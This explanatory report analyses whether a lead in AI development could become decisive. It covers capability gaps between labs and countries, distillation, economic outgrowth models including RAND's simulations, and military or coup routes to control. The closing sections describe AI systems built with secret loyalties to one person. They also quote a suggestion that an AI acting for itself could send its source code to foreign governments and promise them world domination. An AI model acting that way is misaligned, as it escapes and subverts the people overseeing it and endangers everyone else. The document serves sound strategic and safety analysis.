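If the feedback loop did keep accelerating, a short delay could become an enormous gap. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario whose lead author was the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI taking over AI research and progress becoming extremely fast. In a discussion with Tom Davidson about whether other countries could catch up, Kokotajlo guessed that a project six months behind in that scenario might do research about a hundred times more slowly than the leader.

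Davidson estimated that six months in Kokotajlo's scenario amounted to a gap of about a million times in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. He thought this might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast.

A million-fold gain in six months is about 20 doublings, or one every nine days. Cunningham and colleagues give recent growth rates of four to five times a year for training compute and about three times a year for algorithms. Together, these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year, so a million-fold gain would take a little over five years. At twice that pace, which is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead would mean having 12 to 15 times as much effective compute.

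The estimate therefore depends on AI doing nearly all the research, with r well above 1 and enough chips for the experiments. There must also be at least a million-fold improvement left to find. A million-fold is the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, and if the true limit were there, the leader would reach it and stop improving while the follower was still catching up.

The follower must also be unable to copy, steal or rent what the leader has. Kokotajlo argued that people reverse-engineering a product would work at human speed while the leader's AI moved a hundred times faster, so their copy would be obsolete before they finished it. Davidson replied that followers might have capable AI to help them copy, though he accepted that AI six months behind could be too slow in a scenario that fast.

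Even then, the leader is only six months ahead. Davidson pointed out that once the explosion ended, the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo thought that would be too late, because by then the leader would have used its AI to start building an industrial base that the follower couldn't match.

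## How far ahead are the leading developers, and how fast do rivals catch up?

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the follower is six months behind. Real followers are roughly two to ten months behind, depending on the developers compared and the tests used.

The gaps are smallest among the leading American laboratories. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so OpenAI's lead over the other three amounts to two to four months of progress. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain, and it keeps changing. Since 2024, OpenAI and Google have each ranged from slightly ahead of the trend to about six or seven months behind it.

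By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on the index, while Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, ranked Fable 5.2 first. Epoch AI's staff also graded both models by hand on tasks from their own work, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher, so models that tie on benchmarks can still differ on practical tasks.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. They trailed the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in the first five months of 2026. But Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag in 2026 rises to six months.

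Open models also trail closed ones by less on public tests than on private ones, perhaps because their developers train with the public tests in mind. *How far behind are open models?* compares the dates on which open and closed models first reached the same scores on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, though technical faults at the companies hosting the open models may have inflated the private figure. The gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since.

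Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap between China and the US is similar to the gap between open and closed models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind.

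The race looks almost even on other measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

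A small percentage gap in scores can represent many months of progress. In May, the best open model was about 8 points behind the top score on Epoch AI's index. That is only 5 per cent of the top score, but nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The percentage also depends on where the index puts its zero, which is arbitrary.

The gap also depends on the ability being measured. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats the release as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Amodei's estimate for cyber capabilities held up fairly well. In October the best open model for cyber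 tasks, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was still 6 to 7 months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, its real lead is three months longer than its public lead, unless its rivals also hold models back.

### Chips and ideas

Followers have far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Data on companies' total computing budgets is too sparse to track the gap closely over time. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the gap hasn't changed much but could widen over the next few years as American companies build enormous data centres and export controls limit China's supply of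 chips.

So far, this shortage has delayed followers by months rather than years. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, against GPT-5's 150.

Better algorithms help explain this. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that they have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used five times that many to train Grok 4 in 2025.

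If algorithms drive most progress, a lead depends largely on ideas, which rivals can learn much more easily than they can build data centres. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find new ideas sooner, even if rivals keep learning its old ones. It would continually lose its lead and rebuild it, which could produce a fairly steady gap like the one between American and Chinese models.

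### How rivals catch up

Rivals can learn a lot even when a developer publishes little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, several other developers built their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 passed some of the OpenAI model's benchmark scores 4.3 months after that release. Seeing that a method works gives rivals a reason to put effort into finding it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others reverse-engineer what it did.

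Even a company that knew how a new model was made on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing. Copying also hasn't removed the need for research, since MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, in France, but others move to the leaders, which can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Hiring may therefore help the leader as much as its rivals.

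Training on a rival's outputs, usually called distillation, favours the follower more clearly. The follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and researchers have used only about 4 billion to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Google has alleged that one actor sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it worked, according to Fast Company Middle East.

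Distillation helps more with some skills than others. One small model trained on R1's outputs scored 93 per cent on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97, but only 49 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 72. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a follower's computing power go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not eliminate it. Distillation also can't put a follower ahead of the leader, and strong reasoning usually requires reinforcement learning as well.

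When a developer releases a model's weights, the whole system spreads at once, and anyone with suitable computers, including the leader, can run, adapt or study it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. But rivals can catch up this way only while developers keep releasing their weights. Meta, once a prominent advocate of open models, has moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

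Theft could give a follower the leader's best system. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major laboratories had said to him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already" (the Chinese Communist Party). This is second-hand, and intruders with access to a company's network may not have taken its model weights.

Finally, two developers can make similar discoveries without learning each other's secrets. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses. But their models seem to have reached a similar level in at least one difficult field at about the same time.

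The two companies have read much of the same research and built similar kinds of models, so their discoveries were only partly independent. Rivals with less in common might take longer to make the same discoveries. Still, even perfect security couldn't have stopped the second company from making its discovery.

### Can a gradual lead become decisive?

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a lead could become decisive without any sudden jump in capability. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought a country 30 years ahead in the industrial era could have conquered the world, and he imagined Germany in 1939 fighting the armies of 1910. With AI progressing 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. One reader objected that Germany would have run out of fuel, because the world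 of 1910 couldn't have supplied its tanks.

Leads of that length are common in technology. They usually shrink as information leaks to rivals, but Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and institutions. A spy has to get hired and win trust before stealing anything. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. If research ran ten times faster than usual, a four-year lead would amount to 40 years of ordinary progress.

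The argument is also meant to answer Christiano's earlier objection that no small group could out-invent the rest of the world. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use published ideas and keep its own discoveries secret. The leader has all the published ideas plus the largest stock of secret discoveries, so it can stay ahead while making only a small share of the world's discoveries. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over, even if Christiano was right about the pace.

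Christiano replied that a company which hoards its technology gives up the money it could earn by selling it. Its competitors would sell theirs and spend the income on more research and computers. He doubted the protection from spying would be worth that loss. He added that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, so it sounded to him more like a coalition of states than a company. He did think a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

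Kokotajlo answered that AI companies could survive for years on investors' money. But he came to accept that in a rapidly growing economy, the hoarder's share of funding would shrink, and so would its lead. He thought a government could avoid this by taxing the whole economy to fund a secret project. Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it was built. The leading laboratories now do roughly this, which exposes their models to distillation by rivals.

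In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake none of the critics had noticed. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 ideas a year. The leader is a year ahead. If research becomes ten times faster, the rival can find those 100 ideas in about five weeks, so the leader needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

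Whether the hoard can grow that much depends on where the extra progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks a lot.

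Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of accelerating progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He said his original argument was wrong, but he still thought one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research when the acceleration began. When a reader asked whether the advantage might depend on the lead in ideas after all, he allowed that it might.

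The correction therefore matters less if a few laboratories make most of the important discoveries and keep them secret. In that case, a head start could last.

### What it would cost to stop the spread

A leader that wanted to prevent distillation completely would have to stop selling access to its models. It would then lose revenue that helps pay for chips. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. The leader's customers would move to its rivals, and many could do so easily. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

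Protecting ideas would also make research harder. The leader would have to stop publishing, pay people enough to stay and limit how much each of them knew. Researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues are likely to make slower progress. A company that hid its best results would also lose some of the reputation that attracts talent and investment, which Kokotajlo lists among the forces that can lengthen a lead.

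Even then, rivals could make the same discoveries themselves. To prevent that, the leader would have to restrict their research, for example by persuading a government to deny them chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other pressures, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. But export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, and Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or eventually make better ones. The leader would also have to restrict many rivals. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones.

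These costs would matter less to a leader that needed secrecy only briefly. Giving up a year's revenue would ruin most companies, but one that expected to automate its research within months might accept the loss, especially if a government was paying. A leader could also keep its newest model for its own researchers and go on selling the previous one. It would keep most of its customers, and rivals could distil only the older model. Its real lead would grow by however long it held the new model back, and public benchmarks wouldn't show the increase.

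## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

A developer that kept its best model to itself could get far ahead in AI and still own very few factories, mines or power stations. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, a research organisation, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to own most of the world economy just by growing faster, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the essay speculative and doesn't address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

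### The case for outgrowing everyone

National economies have recently grown exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Davidson thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, once robots can handle the physical part. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. With AGI it could, and the output of those workers could be used to build still more.

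He models this with the earlier equation for hyperbolic growth (p = 2), using the same k for every country, so the biggest economy pulls ahead. If two countries follow the same path and one is 50 per cent bigger, the leader is about 14 years ahead when growth is 3 per cent a year. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

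In this example each country grows alone. But countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and all other countries formed a bloc, the US economy would have grown by less than half by the time the bloc had grown tenfold, and the US share of world output would have fallen below 5 per cent.

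A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Any majority is enough in principle, but a narrow one requires much more growth. Under Davidson's equation, a bloc that starts with 51 per cent has to grow about 2,400-fold before it produces 99 per cent of world output, while one that starts with 70 per cent has to grow only about 74-fold. If growth reaches its limits early, a narrow majority may give a bloc little advantage.

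Davidson thinks the US could plausibly get well past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If AI multiplied the ratio between the US economy and everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US would produce about 73 per cent of world output. The same change would raise China's share from about a fifth to two-thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain took four centuries and never came close to producing half of the world's output. Davidson also suggests that an alliance could outgrow the rest of the world. By his figures, the US, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half.

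Even a majority bloc would lose a lot of output if it stopped trading. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing the most advanced chips, and a country that lost access to them would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. A US with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover the lost output in about 19 months. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

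This reply depends on both sides losing about equally. Suppose the US had 60 per cent of world output. If its output fell to a third of its previous level and everyone else's fell only by half, the two sides would have equal output, and the US would have lost the majority that made the break worthwhile.

### Copying and selling

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. A leader that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to make its technology harder to copy, and its own companies would have good reasons not to cooperate.

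AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside any one country. For example, an American AI company could make a lot of money by showing a German manufacturer how to build advanced robots in its existing factory. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. The robots, and the next generation they helped to build, would be in Germany.

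Both companies gain from a deal like this, and so does the rest of Germany, which learns how to make the robots. The US gets richer too, but its share of the world economy may fall. To prevent that, the American government would have to block sales that benefit its own companies, and might lose the customers to Chinese AI. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks such an effort would most likely come from the US and its allies, who could extend their current chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power might also try.

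Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on the essay. He thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it entered the intelligence explosion some months or years early and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Once AI systems did the research, hardly any people would know the important secrets, so spies and departing employees would have little to pass on. Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he suspected more technology spreads through sales and publication than through spying.

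In Kokotajlo's example, Israel has superintelligent AI and a six-month head start. It could sell software, medicines and films to the rest of the world and spend the income on minerals and equipment. By the time the US was converting its first factories to make robots, Israel would already have many far better robots. Kokotajlo first imagined Israel with 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the US with more than ten times as much. He withdrew that version because the US would catch up too quickly, and instead just assumed that the US needed another six months.

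Davidson replied that the leader would go faster if it worked with existing companies, and some of them could charge a high price for their help. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the second developer instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, steal its data or outbid it for its suppliers' parts. Davidson doubted that theft would work, since such companies keep their secrets on machines with no internet connection and in employees' heads. Rebuilding ASML's factories would also take many months. He was more worried that the leader might sabotage the other developers, because ASML would then have no other developer to wait for.

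By the end they agreed that the leader could outgrow everyone else if it got more than half of the world's useful physical capital, such as factories and machines, within about six months of the end of the intelligence explosion. They disagreed about whether factories could multiply that fast.

Poor countries can also fall far behind even if technology reliably reaches them. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* models poor countries that follow the same path of automation as rich ones, but ten years later. The delay arises because automation saves less money where wages are low, not because anyone hoards technology. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Malawi who earns $2,000. If growth in the rich countries rises to 18 per cent a year, then after 25 years average incomes in the developing world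 are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. That would concentrate wealth in the rich countries as a group, though the model doesn't show which of them would get ahead of the others.

### Would the winners stay together?

Davidson also considers the objection that people might refuse to join a majority bloc if they foresaw that a smaller majority within it could later outgrow them. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If each majority kept splitting this way, the bloc would be down to two people after seven rounds.

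Davidson offers four replies. People sometimes take such risks anyway, as the leaders of coups do. A shared ideology, such as democracy, could unite a bloc against outsiders without giving any faction inside it a similar reason to break away. Members might be able to use AI to make promises they couldn't later break. If the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from seceding. Davidson finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing.

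The reply about government doesn't help an alliance, which is the only candidate that already has half of world output. The US and the allies Davidson lists have 50.5 per cent by his figures, so even Australia, with 1.5 per cent, could take the group below half by leaving. (He doesn't count some other allies, such as South Korea.) Such a member could demand full access to the leader's technology in return for staying. An alliance kept together this way might outgrow its rivals, but the country that started with the best AI would have had to share it.

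### One company against the world

A company could coordinate more easily, because it could refuse any sale that would help its competitors catch up. But it would start with a tiny share of the world's physical capital. Davidson imagines a company that is first to automate AI research and uses its lead to buy nearly all the best AI chips, or to win protection from the government. For a while, it controls almost all of the world's high-quality cognitive labour. It then has to build more physical capital than everyone else owns before another company catches up.

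World output is about $100 trillion a year, and Davidson assumes that productive capital is worth four times as much, or $400 trillion. He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and still has nine months left. If its machines can double their own number every month, then

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

That would be more than the rest of the world has, but it depends on extremely fast doubling. When he wrote the essay, Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, while other people's capital also grew. He therefore thought the company was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.

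Later work supports the slower figure. *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the idea that, once machines do all the work, growth depends on how quickly physical capital can reproduce itself. Its calculation uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reports that physical output would double roughly every year, and according to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, this holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. All three use the same method, so they amount to one estimate.

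A country that doubled its output every year would also outgrow the rest of the world slowly. Starting from a quarter of world output, the US would need about 19 months to match everyone else combined, even if no other economy grew. Eight months of such growth, roughly the lead CAISI measured over DeepSeek's best model, would raise its share to about 35 per cent. If factories multiply slowly, it matters more who starts with the most of them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a country could lose the race to AGI and still become the dominant industrial power.

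Davidson later became less confident in his bet against the company. He had measured the doubling time just after AGI, but decided that the relevant moment was the end of the intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better at designing robots. Once rivals caught up in AI, they would have the advantage of more factories, and they would learn faster because they were producing more. The company would therefore have to get ahead in physical capital while its rivals' AI was still worse.

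The doubling time might also shorten as the company expands. One commenter calculated that the company could start with a doubling time of about 2.4 months and still succeed if its growth rate doubled after every three doublings of capital. Davidson thought the most plausible version was a company with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital, and robots that doubled every month at first and then faster. If the doubling time stayed at one month, that company would end up with only $16 trillion, so its success depends almost entirely on faster doubling. He still expected it to fail, but with less confidence than before.

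### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's equation combines everything that drives growth into a single number. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates a leader's advantage into better technology, wider use of AI and more hardware to run it on. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when these reinforce each other so strongly that its lead keeps widening and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance.

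The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following one. T is the gap in technology, D the gap in deployment (how widely each bloc uses AI) and H the gap in hardware. Like L in the earlier model of copying, each is the logarithm of a lead ratio. With the symbols simplified, the equations are:

dT/dt = a·T + β·min(D, H)

dD/dt = ρ·T + b·D − τ·max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = μ·Y + c·H

In the first equation, a describes how a lead in technology grows or shrinks on its own. If a is negative, diffusion is stronger than any self-improvement and the gap tends to close. At a = −0.14, for example, it halves every five years. If a is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap. The β term represents learning from use. A bloc learns only from AI it has the hardware to run, so the equation uses whichever of D and H is smaller.

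In the second equation, people use AI more when it is better (ρ), followers catch up in deployment (b, which is always negative), and a shortage of hardware holds deployment back (τ). In the third, Y is the gap in income per person. The richer bloc can buy more chips and data centres (μ), while old advantages in hardware fade (c, also negative). The leader also gets a boost in all three equations, which lasts for a head start of 3 to 24 months and then fades.

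When hardware is plentiful, the gaps shrink to zero only if

a + b < 0 and a·b > β·ρ

The first condition is that the gaps in technology and deployment, taken together, tend to close by themselves. The second is that this tendency is stronger than the loop in which better technology leads to more use and more use to better technology. For example, if a and b are both −0.2, a·b is 0.04. The lead then disappears if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is only 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.3, since their product is 0.09.

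Sytsma finds three routes to dominance. One is an intelligence explosion, in which a is positive and the technology gap widens by itself. Another is a deployment flywheel, in which a is negative but the leader still pulls ahead because it learns so much from using its AI. This happens when β·ρ is greater than a·b.

The last route, hardware reinvestment, applies when a shortage of hardware limits deployment. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. If investment responds quickly to profits, this loop wins when

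β·μ > a·(c + μ)

For instance, with a = −0.1, c = −0.2 and μ = 0.05, the lead grows if β is above 0.3. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader, even though it slows both blocs, because the leader can afford to spend more on overcoming it.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half. The table shows the share of runs in which the lead shrank and the share in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

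| Head start | Lead shrinks: fast investment | Lead shrinks: slow investment | 100-fold gap: fast investment | 100-fold gap: slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

Making the head start eight times as long hardly changed how often the lead shrank, but it made an enormous gap more common. In the remaining runs, more than a quarter of the total, the lead grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher.

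Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion. Hardware reinvestment accounted for 80 of the others and the deployment flywheel for two. Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

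Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, called full-stack denial, combines controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and data centre construction. The other, ecosystem containment, is meant to limit how widely the leader's AI spreads, for example by persuading allies not to buy it. During an intelligence explosion, the strongest version of denial prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12 per cent of cases, and containment in less than 1 per cent. Without an explosion, strong denial prevented such a gap in 93 per cent of cases and strong containment in 19 per cent.

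Sytsma concludes that the follower has to know which process is driving the lead, and that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps caused by intelligence explosions when it began early enough.

### How much of this comes from the assumptions?

Much of the divergence follows from Sytsma's choice to draw a, the effect of a technology lead on itself, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Because b is always negative, any positive a makes a·b negative, while β·ρ is never below zero. The second stability condition then fails, and for the values Sytsma used, a shortage of hardware doesn't restore stability. The choice of range therefore guaranteed that about 62 per cent of the runs would diverge. Runs without an explosion could diverge too, but only about 5 per cent of them reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 78 per cent of runs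 with one. We can't use the simulations to estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, because Sytsma set that probability.

The upper limit for a may also be too high. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates and assumes that automated research makes the leader's software improve four times as fast. After allowances for diffusion and for progress that doesn't depend on software, the technology gap widens by about 0.5 a year in logarithmic terms. But the equation multiplies a by the existing gap, so setting a to 0.5 makes the gap grow much faster. If the leader starts with a twofold lead and the gap widens by a steady 0.5 a year, the leader will be about 24 times as advanced after five years. With a = 0.5 and no other feedback, it would be about 4,600 times as advanced.

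The condition for the deployment flywheel is easy to meet. With β and ρ drawn evenly from 0 to 1, about 86 per cent of the draws with a negative a satisfy it. Sytsma had no historical evidence for β or ρ, so the range is wide. The flywheel still rarely produced a 100-fold gap, because deployment soon ran into the limits of hardware, after which the outcome depended on reinvestment. How often the flywheel succeeds therefore depends on how scarce chips and electricity are.

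Because of how the equations are built, the size of a lead also has almost no effect on whether it grows. The equations are linear except for the switch between plentiful and scarce hardware, which depends on how D compares with H. Once the head start has faded, multiplying all three gaps by ten multiplies every later gap by ten, so a lead that would have shrunk still shrinks. The share of runs that converged therefore stayed near 20 per cent whatever the head start. This result follows from the form of the equations, so it doesn't show whether large leads behave differently from small ones. With hyperbolic growth and diffusion, as in the earlier example, a fivefold lead can grow under conditions that would make a twofold lead shrink.

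Sytsma points out that the error could also go the other way. If followers copy more as they fall further behind, a gap that would otherwise widen forever could settle at a large but finite size. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the follower's own research separately from what it learns from the leader, with diffusion closing a fixed fraction of the gap each month. Sytsma's *a* combines the leader's self-improvement and diffusion in a single number, which makes it harder to see how much the outcome would change with better security or more copying.

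The results on timing have a similar limitation. In these equations, a policy strong enough to reverse a twofold lead would eventually reverse a fivefold one too. Acting early helps mainly because the leader is further from a 100-fold lead and the policy has more time to work before the simulation stops at 20 years. In reality, a follower might lose its best companies or its access to chips as the gap widened. That would be a better reason to act early, but the model doesn't include it. Denial also looks weak against an intelligence explosion partly because of the policy Sytsma chose to test. Even the strongest version lowered *a* by only 0.06, so most of the explosions continued.

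The model measures income per person, while Davidson asks about total output. The US has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If its income per person were 100 times everyone else's, it would produce about 80 per cent of world output. Israel would produce only about 11 per cent with the same advantage, so a small country would need an even larger lead to outgrow the rest of the world.

Sytsma acknowledges that the model leaves out alliances, war and loss of control of the AI. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, though Sytsma shows that a decisive economic advantage is still possible if AI can replace only some of it. Leaving out alliances matters most for Davidson's argument, in which a leader with less than half of world output loses to everyone else trading together. The model has only two blocs, so the follower has nobody to join. A real follower that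 saw the gap widening could combine its research, chips and markets with those of other countries, and together they might have more hardware than the leader.

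## When does a lead become control over everyone else?

Davidson's argument and RAND's model both leave out fighting. A country could produce most of the world's goods and still be unable to give orders to other countries if they could defend themselves or deter an attack. A leader with a modest economy might also dominate the world if it found a weapon that nobody could resist.

The Gulf War of 1991 is a popular example of a technological lead winning a war. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes how a US-led coalition with no more troops or tanks than Iraq, but military technology 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive,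 because AIs doing research would make decades of progress in military technology in that time. If an intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

But defeating an army doesn't by itself give the winner control of the country. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, and when the US did occupy Iraq in 2003, it spent years fighting an insurgency. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's lead in conventional weapons had taken decades to build.

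### Routes from a lead to control

In Aschenbrenner's account, a lead becomes control mainly through new weapons. He imagines sensors that could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Amadori and colleagues list other proposals, including bioweapons and "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a leader could win any conflict short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it could dictate terms even to nuclear powers.

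A leader could also disable its rivals' AI projects without attacking their armies. If a cyberattack wrecked the other developers' data centres, they would stop catching up, and the leader would no longer need to hurry. The victims could still retaliate, so the leader would have to hide its role or be able to survive the response.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might instead take over a state that already has an army. AI could replace soldiers and officials who disobey. A head of state could therefore openly deploy systems loyal to one person, or developers could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopted. A few people might also have sole access to AI far better at strategy and hacking than anything the authorities had. The group would need a lead over one government's defences, not over the whole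 world. If it succeeded, it would control that country's army, data centres and perhaps nuclear weapons.

Finally, a leader could win allies by offering them weapons, medicines or help against a neighbour. An AI acting for itself might do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such an AI could send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them achieve world domination.

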